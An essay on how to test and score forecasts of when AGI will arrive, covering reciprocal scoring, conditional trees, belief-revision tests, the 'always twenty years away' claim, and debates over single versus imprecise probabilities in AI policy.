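Suppose a forecaster gives a 40 percent chance that AI takes over most AI research by 2030. She thinks AGI has a 60 percent chance of arriving by 2035 if that happens and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't. Her overall probability of AGI by 2035 must then be

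0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30

If she says 50 percent, she contradicts herself, and a trader could exploit this. By her own figures, a ticket that pays $100 if AGI arrives by 2035 is worth $50. A ticket that pays $100 only if AI takes over research and AGI then arrives by 2035 is worth $24, and one that pays $100 only if AGI arrives by 2035 without such a takeover is worth $6. The trader sells her the first ticket for $50 and buys the other two from her for $30. If AGI arrives by 2035, she collects $100 and owes $100, and if it doesn't, no ticket pays, so she loses $20 either way.

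The contradiction doesn't show which number is wrong. Her 50 percent would be consistent if she gave AI an 80 percent chance of taking over research. Consistency also doesn't show that a forecast is accurate. Someone who replaced the 60 and 10 percent with 6 and 1 percent, and concluded that AGI had a 3 percent chance, would also be consistent.

### Reciprocal scoring

Organisers can also score forecasts against other people's forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing people with strong forecasting records into two groups that do not communicate. Each person's prize depends on how close her forecast is to the other group's median. If she expects the other group to try to forecast accurately, her best prediction of their median is her own estimate of the truth.

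To show how this could fail, Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, who win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody would gain by being the only one to change their answer. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the serious work, the others have to do it too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer that people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

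In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten questions that would resolve within a month, on subjects such as Covid-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third entered a lottery in which accuracy did not count. The table shows each group's median error on a standardized scale, where lower is better:

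| Group | Median error |
|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 |

On a second measure, which used each person's whole distribution, people rewarded for matching the panel did slightly worse than those rewarded for accuracy. Reciprocal scoring still motivated people about as well as ordinary scoring did. But the panel was very accurate, and nobody can yet show the same of a panel forecasting AGI.

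In a second study, in August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted American deaths from Covid-19 with and without various policies, such as a mask mandate. The teams ranked the policies' effects in much the same order (a correlation of 0.83). But their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000 deaths, and nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Nobody could have told from the teams' agreement about policies that their forecasts of total deaths were much too low.

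The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that it can reward shared error. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2035 but expects the other group to say 20 percent. If she cares only about the prize, she should say 20. If she cares equally about the prize and the truth, she should say 35, in the model Karger and colleagues use. They reply that a forecaster has little reason to expect bias from people with strong records. That reply is weaker for AI, where superforecasters have underestimated progress on benchmarks.

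Reciprocal scoring can also discourage people from using private information. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 percent chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5 percent. But an unpublished result inside an AI company may be unavailable to everyone on the other team, and a forecaster who knows about it would then score best by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues surveyed participants after the Covid-19 study, and 7 of the 19 who completed the survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, though the differences averaged only about 15 percent.

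In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere mentions another option, which is to ask forecasters what a different group will predict in a year. This question resolves soon and rewards forecasters for anticipating how new evidence will change minds, but they are still forecasting opinion.

The Bayesian truth serum, which the behavioural economist Drazen Prelec published in 2004, also works without a known outcome. Each respondent gives her own answer and predicts what share of people will give each answer. She earns points for accurate predictions, and her own answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 40 percent of respondents say that AGI will arrive before 2040, and the typical prediction was 25 percent. That answer scores ln(40/25) = 0.47, and the opposite answer scores ln(60/75) = −0.22.

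The minority scores better here under Prelec's method, whereas reciprocal scoring would have rewarded people for moving towards the median. Prelec's method encourages honesty because people who hold a view tend to think it is more common than others do, so each person expects the group to underestimate how many share her view. Karger and colleagues cite research in which the method made answers to online surveys more honest. But people can all answer honestly and still be wrong about AGI.

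### Conditional trees

Forecasters can sometimes learn about a distant event by choosing near-term questions whose answers would change their long-term forecast. The forecaster who gives AGI by 2035 a 30 percent chance already has one such question, which is whether AI will have taken over most AI research by 2030. She should raise her forecast to 60 percent if it has and lower it to 10 percent if it hasn't.

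A question's value of information depends on how far each answer would move the forecast and how likely each answer is. A simple version of this measure uses the average squared change. For the question about AI research, this is

0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.06

If she could find out directly whether AGI will arrive by 2035, the average squared change in her forecast would be 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, which is the maximum. The question about AI research provides about 29 percent of that. A question about a more dramatic event can be much less useful. If an event has a 1 percent chance of happening and would raise her forecast to 95 percent, asking about it provides only about 2 percent of the maximum, because she will almost certainly learn that it did not happen.

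McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, used this idea to study the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. For the Forecasting Research Institute, they interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would substantially change their estimates of this risk, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely the events were and how each outcome would change their view. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Some of the scores were:

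| Question | Source | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of basic rights or services | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
| A project to align superintelligent AI succeeds | Platform | 0.28% |
| AI matches human intelligence | Platform | 0.14% |

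Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every platform question. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions. The comparison somewhat favours the interview questions, because people often follow a platform question out of interest in its topic rather than in what it implies about extinction. Even the best question provided only about 6 percent as much information as learning the final answer would.

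The low score for AI matching human intelligence also shows that a question's value depends on who is answering. The eight superforecasters were sceptical about extinction, and learning that AI had matched people would hardly have changed their minds. They put more weight on concrete harms than the experts did. The experts were all highly concerned about the risk and were more interested in AI's capabilities and whether developers had aligned it. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* adds that people who disagree often think about the world in different terms, so a list of shared questions may miss what divides them.

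McCaslin and colleagues warn that eight people is a small sample and that the forecasters had to make hard judgements about small probabilities very quickly. The scores also measure how much people said they would change their minds. Whether they do will become clearer in 2030, when many of the questions resolve.

### Testing revisions

Before a question resolves, a series of revised forecasts can show whether someone is overreacting to news. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, define the uncertainty of a probability p as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50 percent and zero at 0 or 100 percent. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in the probability. For someone who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

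Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with a person who watches two coin tosses and forecasts the chance that both land heads. She starts at 25 percent. If the first toss is tails, which happens half the time, she drops to zero and stays there, for a movement of 0.25² = 1/16. If the first toss is heads, she rises to 50 percent and then goes to 0 or 100 percent, for a movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The average is 3/16, which equals her initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

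When a probability changes from p to p′, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty works out as

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

A forecaster who updates correctly cannot expect her probability to rise or fall on average, so p − p′ and the whole expression both average zero. If the expression's average is positive, her probability tends to drift back towards 50 percent, which suggests that she keeps changing her mind without learning much.

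In data on more than 3,000 forecasters and nearly 300 geopolitical events, Augenblick and Rabin found about 20 percent more movement than reduction in uncertainty. Forecasters who revised their forecasts too much on one question also tended to do so on others. AI forecasters risk the same error because they receive new benchmark results and company announcements every few weeks.

Like the coherence test, this test can't show that a forecast is accurate. If someone says 3 percent every month, her forecasts show no movement and no change in uncertainty, so she passes until the event happens or becomes impossible. The test also needs a lot of data. For a single question that starts at 50 percent, a correct updater's total movement will exceed 2.69 at most 5 percent of the time. A forecaster would have to swing between 40 and 60 percent about 67 times to reach that total. For tests that combine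 many questions, Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3.

Public records of AI forecasts fall far short of this. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) includes two pairs of probabilities for fixed dates, and Cotra's revision provides a third:

| Forecaster | Event | Change | Movement | Change in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
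| Kokotajlo, 2018 to 2020 | Human-level AI by 2040 | 30% to 40% | 0.01 | +0.03 |
| Lifland, 2021 to 2022 | Transformative AI or AGI by 2036 | about 10% to 20% | 0.01 | +0.07 |
| Cotra, 2020 to 2022 | Transformative AI by 2036 | 15% to 35% | 0.04 | +0.10 |

All three forecasters moved towards 50 percent and became more uncertain, which would be a sign of overreaction if it kept happening. But total movement is only 0.06, one fiftieth of the recommended minimum. The forecasters were also watching the same language models improve, so their revisions are hardly three separate tests.

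Most published revisions are to median dates, and the test does not apply to them. Repeated swings between 1 and 99 percent are suspicious because a probability can't go below 0 or above 100, but dates have no such limits. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values, however erratic, could come from someone who updates correctly. To test expected dates, a reader would also need the forecaster's variance at each revision. Medians are even harder to test because they can drift steadily in one direction without any error by the forecaster.

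The Metaculus dates for 2025 and 2026 have this problem, and the people who forecast on the site also change over time, so its median can move even if nobody changes their mind. A fair test would need the same group to record its probability of AGI by a fixed date, such as the end of 2030, throughout both years.

A reader asked AI Futures Project whether another year of data should make its forecasters less uncertain about when an Automated Coder will arrive. The project answered that uncertainty should fall on average but could rise if timelines lengthened, because the probability would then be spread over more years. This fits Augenblick and Rabin's result, which concerns averages and allows uncertainty to rise in a particular year.

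Forecasters sometimes revise their forecasts for reasons other than new evidence. Commenting on Kokotajlo and colleagues' April 2026 update, one reader gave his own medians, then corrected them after thinking more carefully and said his views were not very stable on reflection. Rebuilding a forecasting model can also change a forecast without new evidence.

### Whether AGI is always the same distance away

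Sceptics often say that AGI has been twenty years away for decades. The best-known evidence is *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), in which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to the 1950s. Over a third put it 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked much like non-experts', which suggested that expertise did not help.

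In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported that the comparison between experts and non-experts resulted from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. When AI Impacts sorted the predictions by profession, the groups did differ. People working specifically on AGI expected it considerably sooner than other AI researchers did, perhaps because optimists are more likely to choose that work.

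The error did not affect the cluster of predictions at 15 to 25 years, but most predictions fell outside that cluster, so it is weaker evidence than the joke about AGI implies. Many predictions were also statements that people chose to make in public, and someone who expects AI in 80 years has less reason to announce it. Such a collection could show many predictions of about 20 years in every decade even if most researchers expected a much longer wait.

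A forecaster's predicted date can also keep receding even if she makes no mistake. Suppose she knows that AGI, if it has not yet arrived, has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year. The chance that it has not arrived after n years is 0.9ⁿ, which falls to one half at n = 6.6, so her median forecast is 6.6 years away. If a year passes without AGI, the chance for the next year is still 10 percent. Her median is still 6.6 years away, so her predicted date is now a year later. There is a 35 percent chance that this happens ten years in a row.

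She can predict that her median will probably move later, but this isn't a bias she needs to correct now. Each year that AGI doesn't arrive, her probability for any fixed date falls slightly, and the 10 percent chance that it does arrive that year balances this. For example, she gives AGI a 65.1 percent chance of arriving within ten years. After one year, there is a 90 percent chance that her probability for that same date will have fallen to 61.3 percent and a 10 percent chance that it will have risen to 100 percent, which still averages to 65.1 percent.

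If a forecaster is unsure of the yearly chance of AGI, her median arrival date can move later by more than one year for each year that passes without it. Under Laplace's rule, after n years without AGI the median is n + 1 years away, so each further year without AGI makes the median date two years later.

When a forecaster keeps pushing back her predicted date for AGI, the delays are weak evidence against her at first and become strong evidence only after decades. A yearly chance of 2 percent makes ten years without AGI 2.3 times as likely as a yearly chance of 10 percent does, and it makes thirty years without AGI about 13 times as likely.

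Recent forecasts don't fit the claim that AGI is always the same distance away. The Metaculus median was about 50 years away in 2020, 17 in late 2022 and 7 in early 2026. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median for high-level machine intelligence was 38 years away in 2022, 24 in 2023 and about 17 at the end of 2024. AI Futures Project has also published a history of two of its forecasters' medians for AGI:

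| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Years away | Lifland's median | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | 52 | | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | 30 | | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 8 | 2060 | 39 |
| 2022 (Lifland in July, Kokotajlo in December) | 2027 | 5 | 2050 | 28 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 3 | 2038 | 14 |
| Around the start of 2025 | 2027 | 2 | 2032 | 8 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 3 | 2031 | 6 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 4 | 2033 | 8 |
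| November 2025 | 2030 | 5 | 2035 | 10 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | 5 | Start of 2035 | 9 |

The earliest entries are rough. For example, the AI Futures Project inferred Kokotajlo's 2070 date from his estimate of a 30 percent chance of human-level AI by 2040.

The apparent trend in Kokotajlo's forecasts depends heavily on the starting point. He put AGI just under five years away in both December 2022 and January 2026, but between 2018 and January 2026 his estimate of the time remaining fell by about 47 years.

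During 2025 his median moved about three and a half years later. If the yearly chance were constant, the passing of a year would move the median only one year later, so most of the change must have had other causes. Kokotajlo attributed the first step, from 2027 to 2028 in February, mainly to an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between benchmark scores and real work. He thought the slowdown in gains from pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a language model) had probably shaped his intuitions too. By November, when his median was 2030, he thought progress was somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. Lifland's revision in July was partly a response to corrections to the group's model. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved both men's medians for the Automated Coder more than a year earlier.

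Later medians aren't fully comparable with those in the table. According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, the group decided in August 2026 that all its forecasts would assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Some forecasters already assumed this. For anyone who had not, leaving out possible government slowdowns would make the median earlier without any new evidence about AI.

Probabilities for a fixed date make changes in a forecast easier to judge. A forecaster who gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving each year starts with a 65 percent chance that it arrives within ten years. If five years pass without it, her probability for that deadline should fall to 41 percent. If she still says 65 percent, she has nearly doubled her yearly estimate, to 19 percent, and readers can ask her what evidence justified the increase.

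## Whether to state a single probability

All of these checks require a number. Some critics think the evidence is too thin to support one, or at least that governments shouldn't act on one.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), is the best-known case against stating a single probability. It appeared on their blog, which now has the same name as their later essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. A forecaster can defend an estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction with past frequencies, a theory or a record of good judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three fail.

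Their first premise is that human extinction caused by AI has no suitable reference class. They accept that suitability is a matter of degree. A car insurer's estimate might vary by 20 percent depending on which past drivers it uses and still be good enough for selling insurance. But people have compared extinction by AI with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, and none of these indicates how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

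They also argue that there is no adequate theory. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to work out how often large ones should occur. AI risk depends on technological progress and governance, which no one can model in this way. Models based on the brain's computation rest on much shakier assumptions and don't address loss of control.

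Forecasters must therefore rely on judgement, and their estimates vary enormously. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of superforecasters put it close to zero. These figures differ by a factor of at least 100, even though the participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

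Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't show who is right, because scoring rules barely detect exaggerated small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never says less than 1 percent. They calculate that showing reliably that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts from each, using the logarithmic score. That number is so large largely because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, about 110,000 would be enough, or about 1,100 if every event had a true probability below 1 percent. But nobody has a record that long on rare events involving AI, so track records still can't show who is right about very small risks.

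The last premise is that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could reasonably accept, and that a number nobody can justify is not such a reason. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that extinction estimates should not guide public policy. They don't object to companies using such estimates, or claim that one-off events can't have probabilities.

### Which premises apply to timelines

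The premise about reference classes applies almost as strongly to timelines. Davidson's estimates of the chance of AGI within ten years ranged from 0.3 to 7.8 percent, depending on the reference class. But timeline forecasters can also use measured trends in computing power and AI performance, whereas nobody has a comparable measure of how close people are to losing control of AI.

The premise about theory partly applies. We have no theory of how long a time horizon or how much computation AGI requires. But the growth of computing power and the efficiency of algorithms can be measured, and critics used such measurements to find the main error in Cotra's model.

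The argument about small risks mostly fails for AGI timelines, because few forecasters think AGI by 2035 is a one-in-a-million event. About a dozen independent questions can distinguish a forecaster who says 10 percent from one who says 40 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think that success in predicting AI milestones is evidence of future success, but it is unclear whether that skill extends to AGI.

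Narayanan and Kapoor worry about what the milestones in AI forecasts mean. More than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it mattered little for policy, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams.

Timeline estimates also differ by less. The five models Epoch AI reviewed put the probability of transformative AI by 2050 between 8 and 47 percent, a sixfold difference rather than a hundredfold one. The political premise also depends on the policy, since Narayanan and Kapoor accept that preparing for economic disruption needs less justification than restricting AI development. If a government restricted AI because AGI might arrive by 2030, it would be relying on an estimate of harm as well as a date, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would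 still apply to the estimate of harm.

### Whether refusing a number hides one

The usual argument for stating a probability is that decisions imply probabilities anyway. Suppose an official can pay 10 for a precaution that would prevent a loss of 100. On average, the precaution saves money if the chance of the loss is above 10 percent. If she doesn't buy it, she is acting as though the chance is lower, and refusing to state a number only prevents other people from questioning that assumption.

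This reply can be made to Narayanan and Kapoor because they advise governments to reject restrictions on AI development and say that such restrictions would probably increase the risk. In a comment on their blog, then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked how they could be confident of this if the risk is so uncertain. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and he asked whether policies shouldn't also help if it is high. They also say that the burden of proof lies with people who want to limit freedom, which is a reason to demand more from them but isn't evidence that the risk is low.

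Vague words can hide an estimate too. Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that "unlikely" could mean 5 percent or 25 percent, which may call for different decisions. He also argues that a probability doesn't need to show how much evidence is behind it, and that anyone who wants to know can ask. A fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, and so does a biased coin if you don't know which side it favours.

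Alexander says that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50 percent, and that people who find this absurd must know something. But complete ignorance doesn't imply a single probability, because the number depends on how the possibilities are divided. If a forecaster assigns equal probabilities to "AGI by 2035" and "no AGI by 2035", the chance of AGI by 2035 is 50 percent. If she splits the second possibility into "2036 to 2050" and "later or never" and assigns equal probabilities to all three, the chance of AGI by 2035 falls to a third.

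Decisions also don't always imply a single probability. If the official would pay 4 for the precaution but not 10, her choices show at most that she puts the chance between 4 and 10 percent, and they may not show even that. The economist Daniel Ellsberg devised a problem in which one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability explains this preference, because red and black can't both have less than an even chance in the second urn.

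Defenders of single probabilities can answer that these people are making a mistake, but that is a claim about how people should decide, and no longer about what every decision already implies.

*Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* suggests deciding without probabilities, by proposing options, criticising them and choosing the one that holds up best. This can expose bad options, but anyone criticising an expensive precaution will soon ask about the probability of the loss it is meant to prevent.

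Alexander is right that a number is clearer than "unlikely", but the evidence behind the number also matters to a decision. Suppose two officials both say 20 percent, and next month's news could move the first only to 19 or 21 percent but the second to 5 or 60. The second has much more reason to wait a month before deciding, so a forecaster's readers need to know how much her estimate could change as well as the estimate itself.

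### Knightian uncertainty and imprecise probability

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities or can measure them, from uncertainty, where they can't. A casino faces risk at the roulette table, while someone founding the first company in a new industry faces what economists now call Knightian uncertainty.

Forecasts of AGI fall somewhere between the two. A forecaster may be confident that the chance of AGI by 2035 is more than one in a million but have no good grounds to choose between 10 and 30 percent. She can express this with an imprecise probability, which is a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares the set to a committee whose members each have an exact opinion.

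If the committee's estimates of the chance that AGI arrives by 2035 run from 5 to 40 percent, the chance that it does not runs from 60 to 95 percent. The range alone gives no reason to think 20 percent is a better estimate than 6 percent. If the forecaster could say how much weight each value deserved, she could average them into a single probability.

The standard approach updates every probability in the set on new evidence. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the 5 percent to 14 percent and the 40 percent to 67 percent. The range is now wider, but all of it is above 10 percent, so the official's precaution is worth buying at every probability in the set.

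### One decision under three rules

Before that evidence arrives, the members differ. If the chance of the loss is between 5 and 40 percent, doing nothing costs between 5 and 40 on average, while the precaution always costs 10.

Under a worst-case rule, the official compares the worst average result of each option, which is 40 for doing nothing and 10 for the precaution, so she buys the precaution. Troffaes (2018) compares this rule, called Γ-maximin, with several others in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* and shows that they can lead to different choices. The main objection is that the most pessimistic member alone determines the choice. The official would pay up to 40 for the precaution, and adding a member who said 90 percent would raise that to 90. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about Pascal's wager applies here because, if the possible loss is large enough,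 even a tiny upper estimate of its probability can justify almost any precaution.

Under a midpoint rule, she again buys the precaution, because the midpoint of the range is 22.5 percent, which is above 10 percent. But this rule turns the range back into the single number that she thought the evidence couldn't support. The result can also depend on how she calculates the middle. For a range of 1 to 25 percent, the arithmetic mean is 13 percent and the geometric mean of odds is 5.5 percent, so she would buy the precaution only if she used the arithmetic mean.

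*What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* explains a rule called maximality, under which she prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability in the set. Doing nothing is better at 5 percent and the precaution is better at 40 percent, so she may choose either, and she can put off buying the precaution until she learns more.

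Whether waiting is wise depends on how soon the evidence will come. Suppose a perfect test next year will show whether the loss is coming, and she can still buy the precaution then. Let p be the chance that the loss is coming, and q the chance that, if it is, it strikes before the test. Waiting costs on average

p × (100q + 10(1 − q))

If p is 40 percent and q is 10 percent, the expected cost of waiting is 7.6, which is less than the 10 she would pay now. If q is 50 percent, the expected cost is 22. Waiting costs less on average than buying now for every p from 5 to 40 percent only if q is below one in six.

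The main objection to waiting is that the evidence may come too late. Bradley, in a thesis defending imprecise probabilities, gives the example of flood defences, which engineers must design before they know how often floods will happen. Toby Ord thinks uncertainty about AI timelines will probably last until transformative AI is almost here, when only blunt, hurried responses will be possible.

Another problem with maximality is that it allows people to turn down a sure gain. Suppose someone with the 5 to 40 percent range can pay $20 for a ticket worth $100 if AGI arrives by 2035, and $70 for one worth $100 if it doesn't. She may refuse the first because it is worth only $5 if the probability of AGI is 5 percent, and the second because it is worth only $60 if that probability is 40 percent. But the two together cost $90 and are certain to pay $100, so by refusing both she gives up a sure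 $10. The philosopher Adam Elga used a problem of this kind to argue that probabilities should be exact, and *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* calls his challenge pressing.

Chandler argues in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga did not establish his case. One possible answer to Elga is to apply maximality to whole plans instead of single purchases. Buying both tickets beats buying neither at every probability in the range, so the rule would then forbid refusing both. This works if the buyer knows that both offers are coming, but a government facing a series of decisions about AI often won't know which decisions are coming.

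### Planning for a wide spread of dates

In *Broad Timelines*, written for Forethought, Ord argues that people should plan for many possible dates instead of choosing between short and long timelines. He divides Kokotajlo's distribution for the arrival of transformative AI by American presidential term: 28 percent in the current term, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after and 24 percent later. Someone who prepared only for the most likely term would have about a two in three chance of preparing for the wrong one.

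Ord also warns officials against choosing whichever credible date they like best. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year can't ignore that risk just because experts also find it credible that the volcano will stay quiet.

Ord recommends that society hedge against the early arrival of transformative AI by preparing for it more than its probability alone would justify. But he thinks people already working on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more. A book, for example, takes about five years to have much effect. Ord gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so a book keeps roughly 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. Critics can reply that work aimed at early arrival often remains useful if transformative AI arrives late, whereas a book that appears too late may be worth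 nothing.

A broad timeline like Ord's still gives an exact probability for each period, but his conclusion about the book would hold with a less exact estimate. If the chance of transformative AI within five years were anywhere from 5 to 40 percent, the book would keep 60 to 95 percent of its value, so it would still be worth more than an alternative with half the book's full value.

Sarma and colleagues consider predictions of specific years unreliable and recommend investments that are useful whenever AGI arrives, such as technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination. Other policies make sense only on some timelines, such as strict near-term safety requirements if AGI is close, or waiting to see how AI affects jobs if it isn't. Governments should state which timeline they are assuming and revisit that assumption as evidence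 arrives.

Robust actions reduce the need for a probability but don't remove it. Suppose the official has a third option, a testing programme that costs 2, brings other benefits worth 3 and would reduce the loss from 100 to 60. It beats doing nothing even if there is no risk. But the full precaution beats the programme if the chance of the loss is above about 18 percent, so she can't choose between them without some view of where in the range the probability lies. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty. Preparing too little for AGI could be disastrous, but that argument could justify almost unlimited spending, and money spent on speculative risks can't be spent on present ones.

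Their plan also adapts to different kinds of evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI can demonstrably do, even before its release, while help for workers can respond to changes in jobs and wages. Support for research should continue throughout.

Sarma and colleagues want concrete triggers for reassessment, but they advise against triggers that automatically set off a policy. AI has already passed professional exams and saturated difficult benchmarks without much change in policy, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. This is sensible, but a trigger that commits nobody to anything is easy to ignore. A government could promise to publish a revised forecast within a month of the trigger, without deciding in advance what policy should follow.

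Very short timelines could defeat this approach. Sarma and colleagues warn that some credible forecasters expect AGI within one to four years, which might be too soon to complete much of the preparation the paper recommends. At the recent rate of progress, AI would take about 13 months to go from completing month-long software projects, roughly the paper's proposed trigger, to completing year-long ones. But expanding unemployment insurance and retraining takes years of legislative and administrative work. Sarma and colleagues conclude that governments should start now and favour actions they can carry out quickly. The more probability an official gives to AGI within three years, the less she should rely on a trigger to decide when to begin.

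### A range without probabilities

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes four scenarios for AI in 2030, developed by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries:

- Progress stalls, and AI does some tasks that take people hours, but unreliably.
- Progress slows, and AI becomes a useful assistant with little ability to learn new skills.
- Progress continues, and AI completes many professional tasks that take people a month.
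- Progress accelerates, and AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks.

The report calls all four scenarios "plausible" but gives none of them a probability. It says planning for several scenarios is essential because the evidence has gaps. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* notes that the report makes no specific policy recommendations, which may make it easier to leave the probabilities out.

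Calling a scenario "plausible" avoids false precision, but the word could mean 5 percent or 50. If the official's loss would happen only in the fastest scenario, she can't tell whether to buy her precaution. The appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe* gives probabilities for a similar set of outcomes, with 5 percent for a plateau, 50 for progress at the current pace and 45 for acceleration. These are the institute's own judgements about the next 36 months and may be badly wrong, but readers can see and dispute them. The institute still looked for robust policies, and lists 19 measures that it recommends in every scenario and 12 that depend on which one happens.

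The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does quote probabilities elsewhere. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years to 2024. The median was 20 percent among specialists in AI forecasting and 8 percent among superforecasters. If the official's loss depended on such an acceleration, the first estimate would justify her precaution and the second would not. These figures are much more useful for her decision than a statement that acceleration is plausible.

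Leaving out probabilities also makes it harder to show how new evidence has changed the outlook. In February 2026, the report estimated that AI could complete software tasks of up to 30 minutes 80 percent of the time, and projected that tasks lasting hours would follow in 2027 or 2028. By September, GPT-6 Astra could probably complete tasks of 7 to 10 hours at that success rate. A forecaster who had assigned probabilities to the four scenarios could shift some probability from the slower ones to the faster ones, while one who had only called all four plausible could record the change only by ruling one out.
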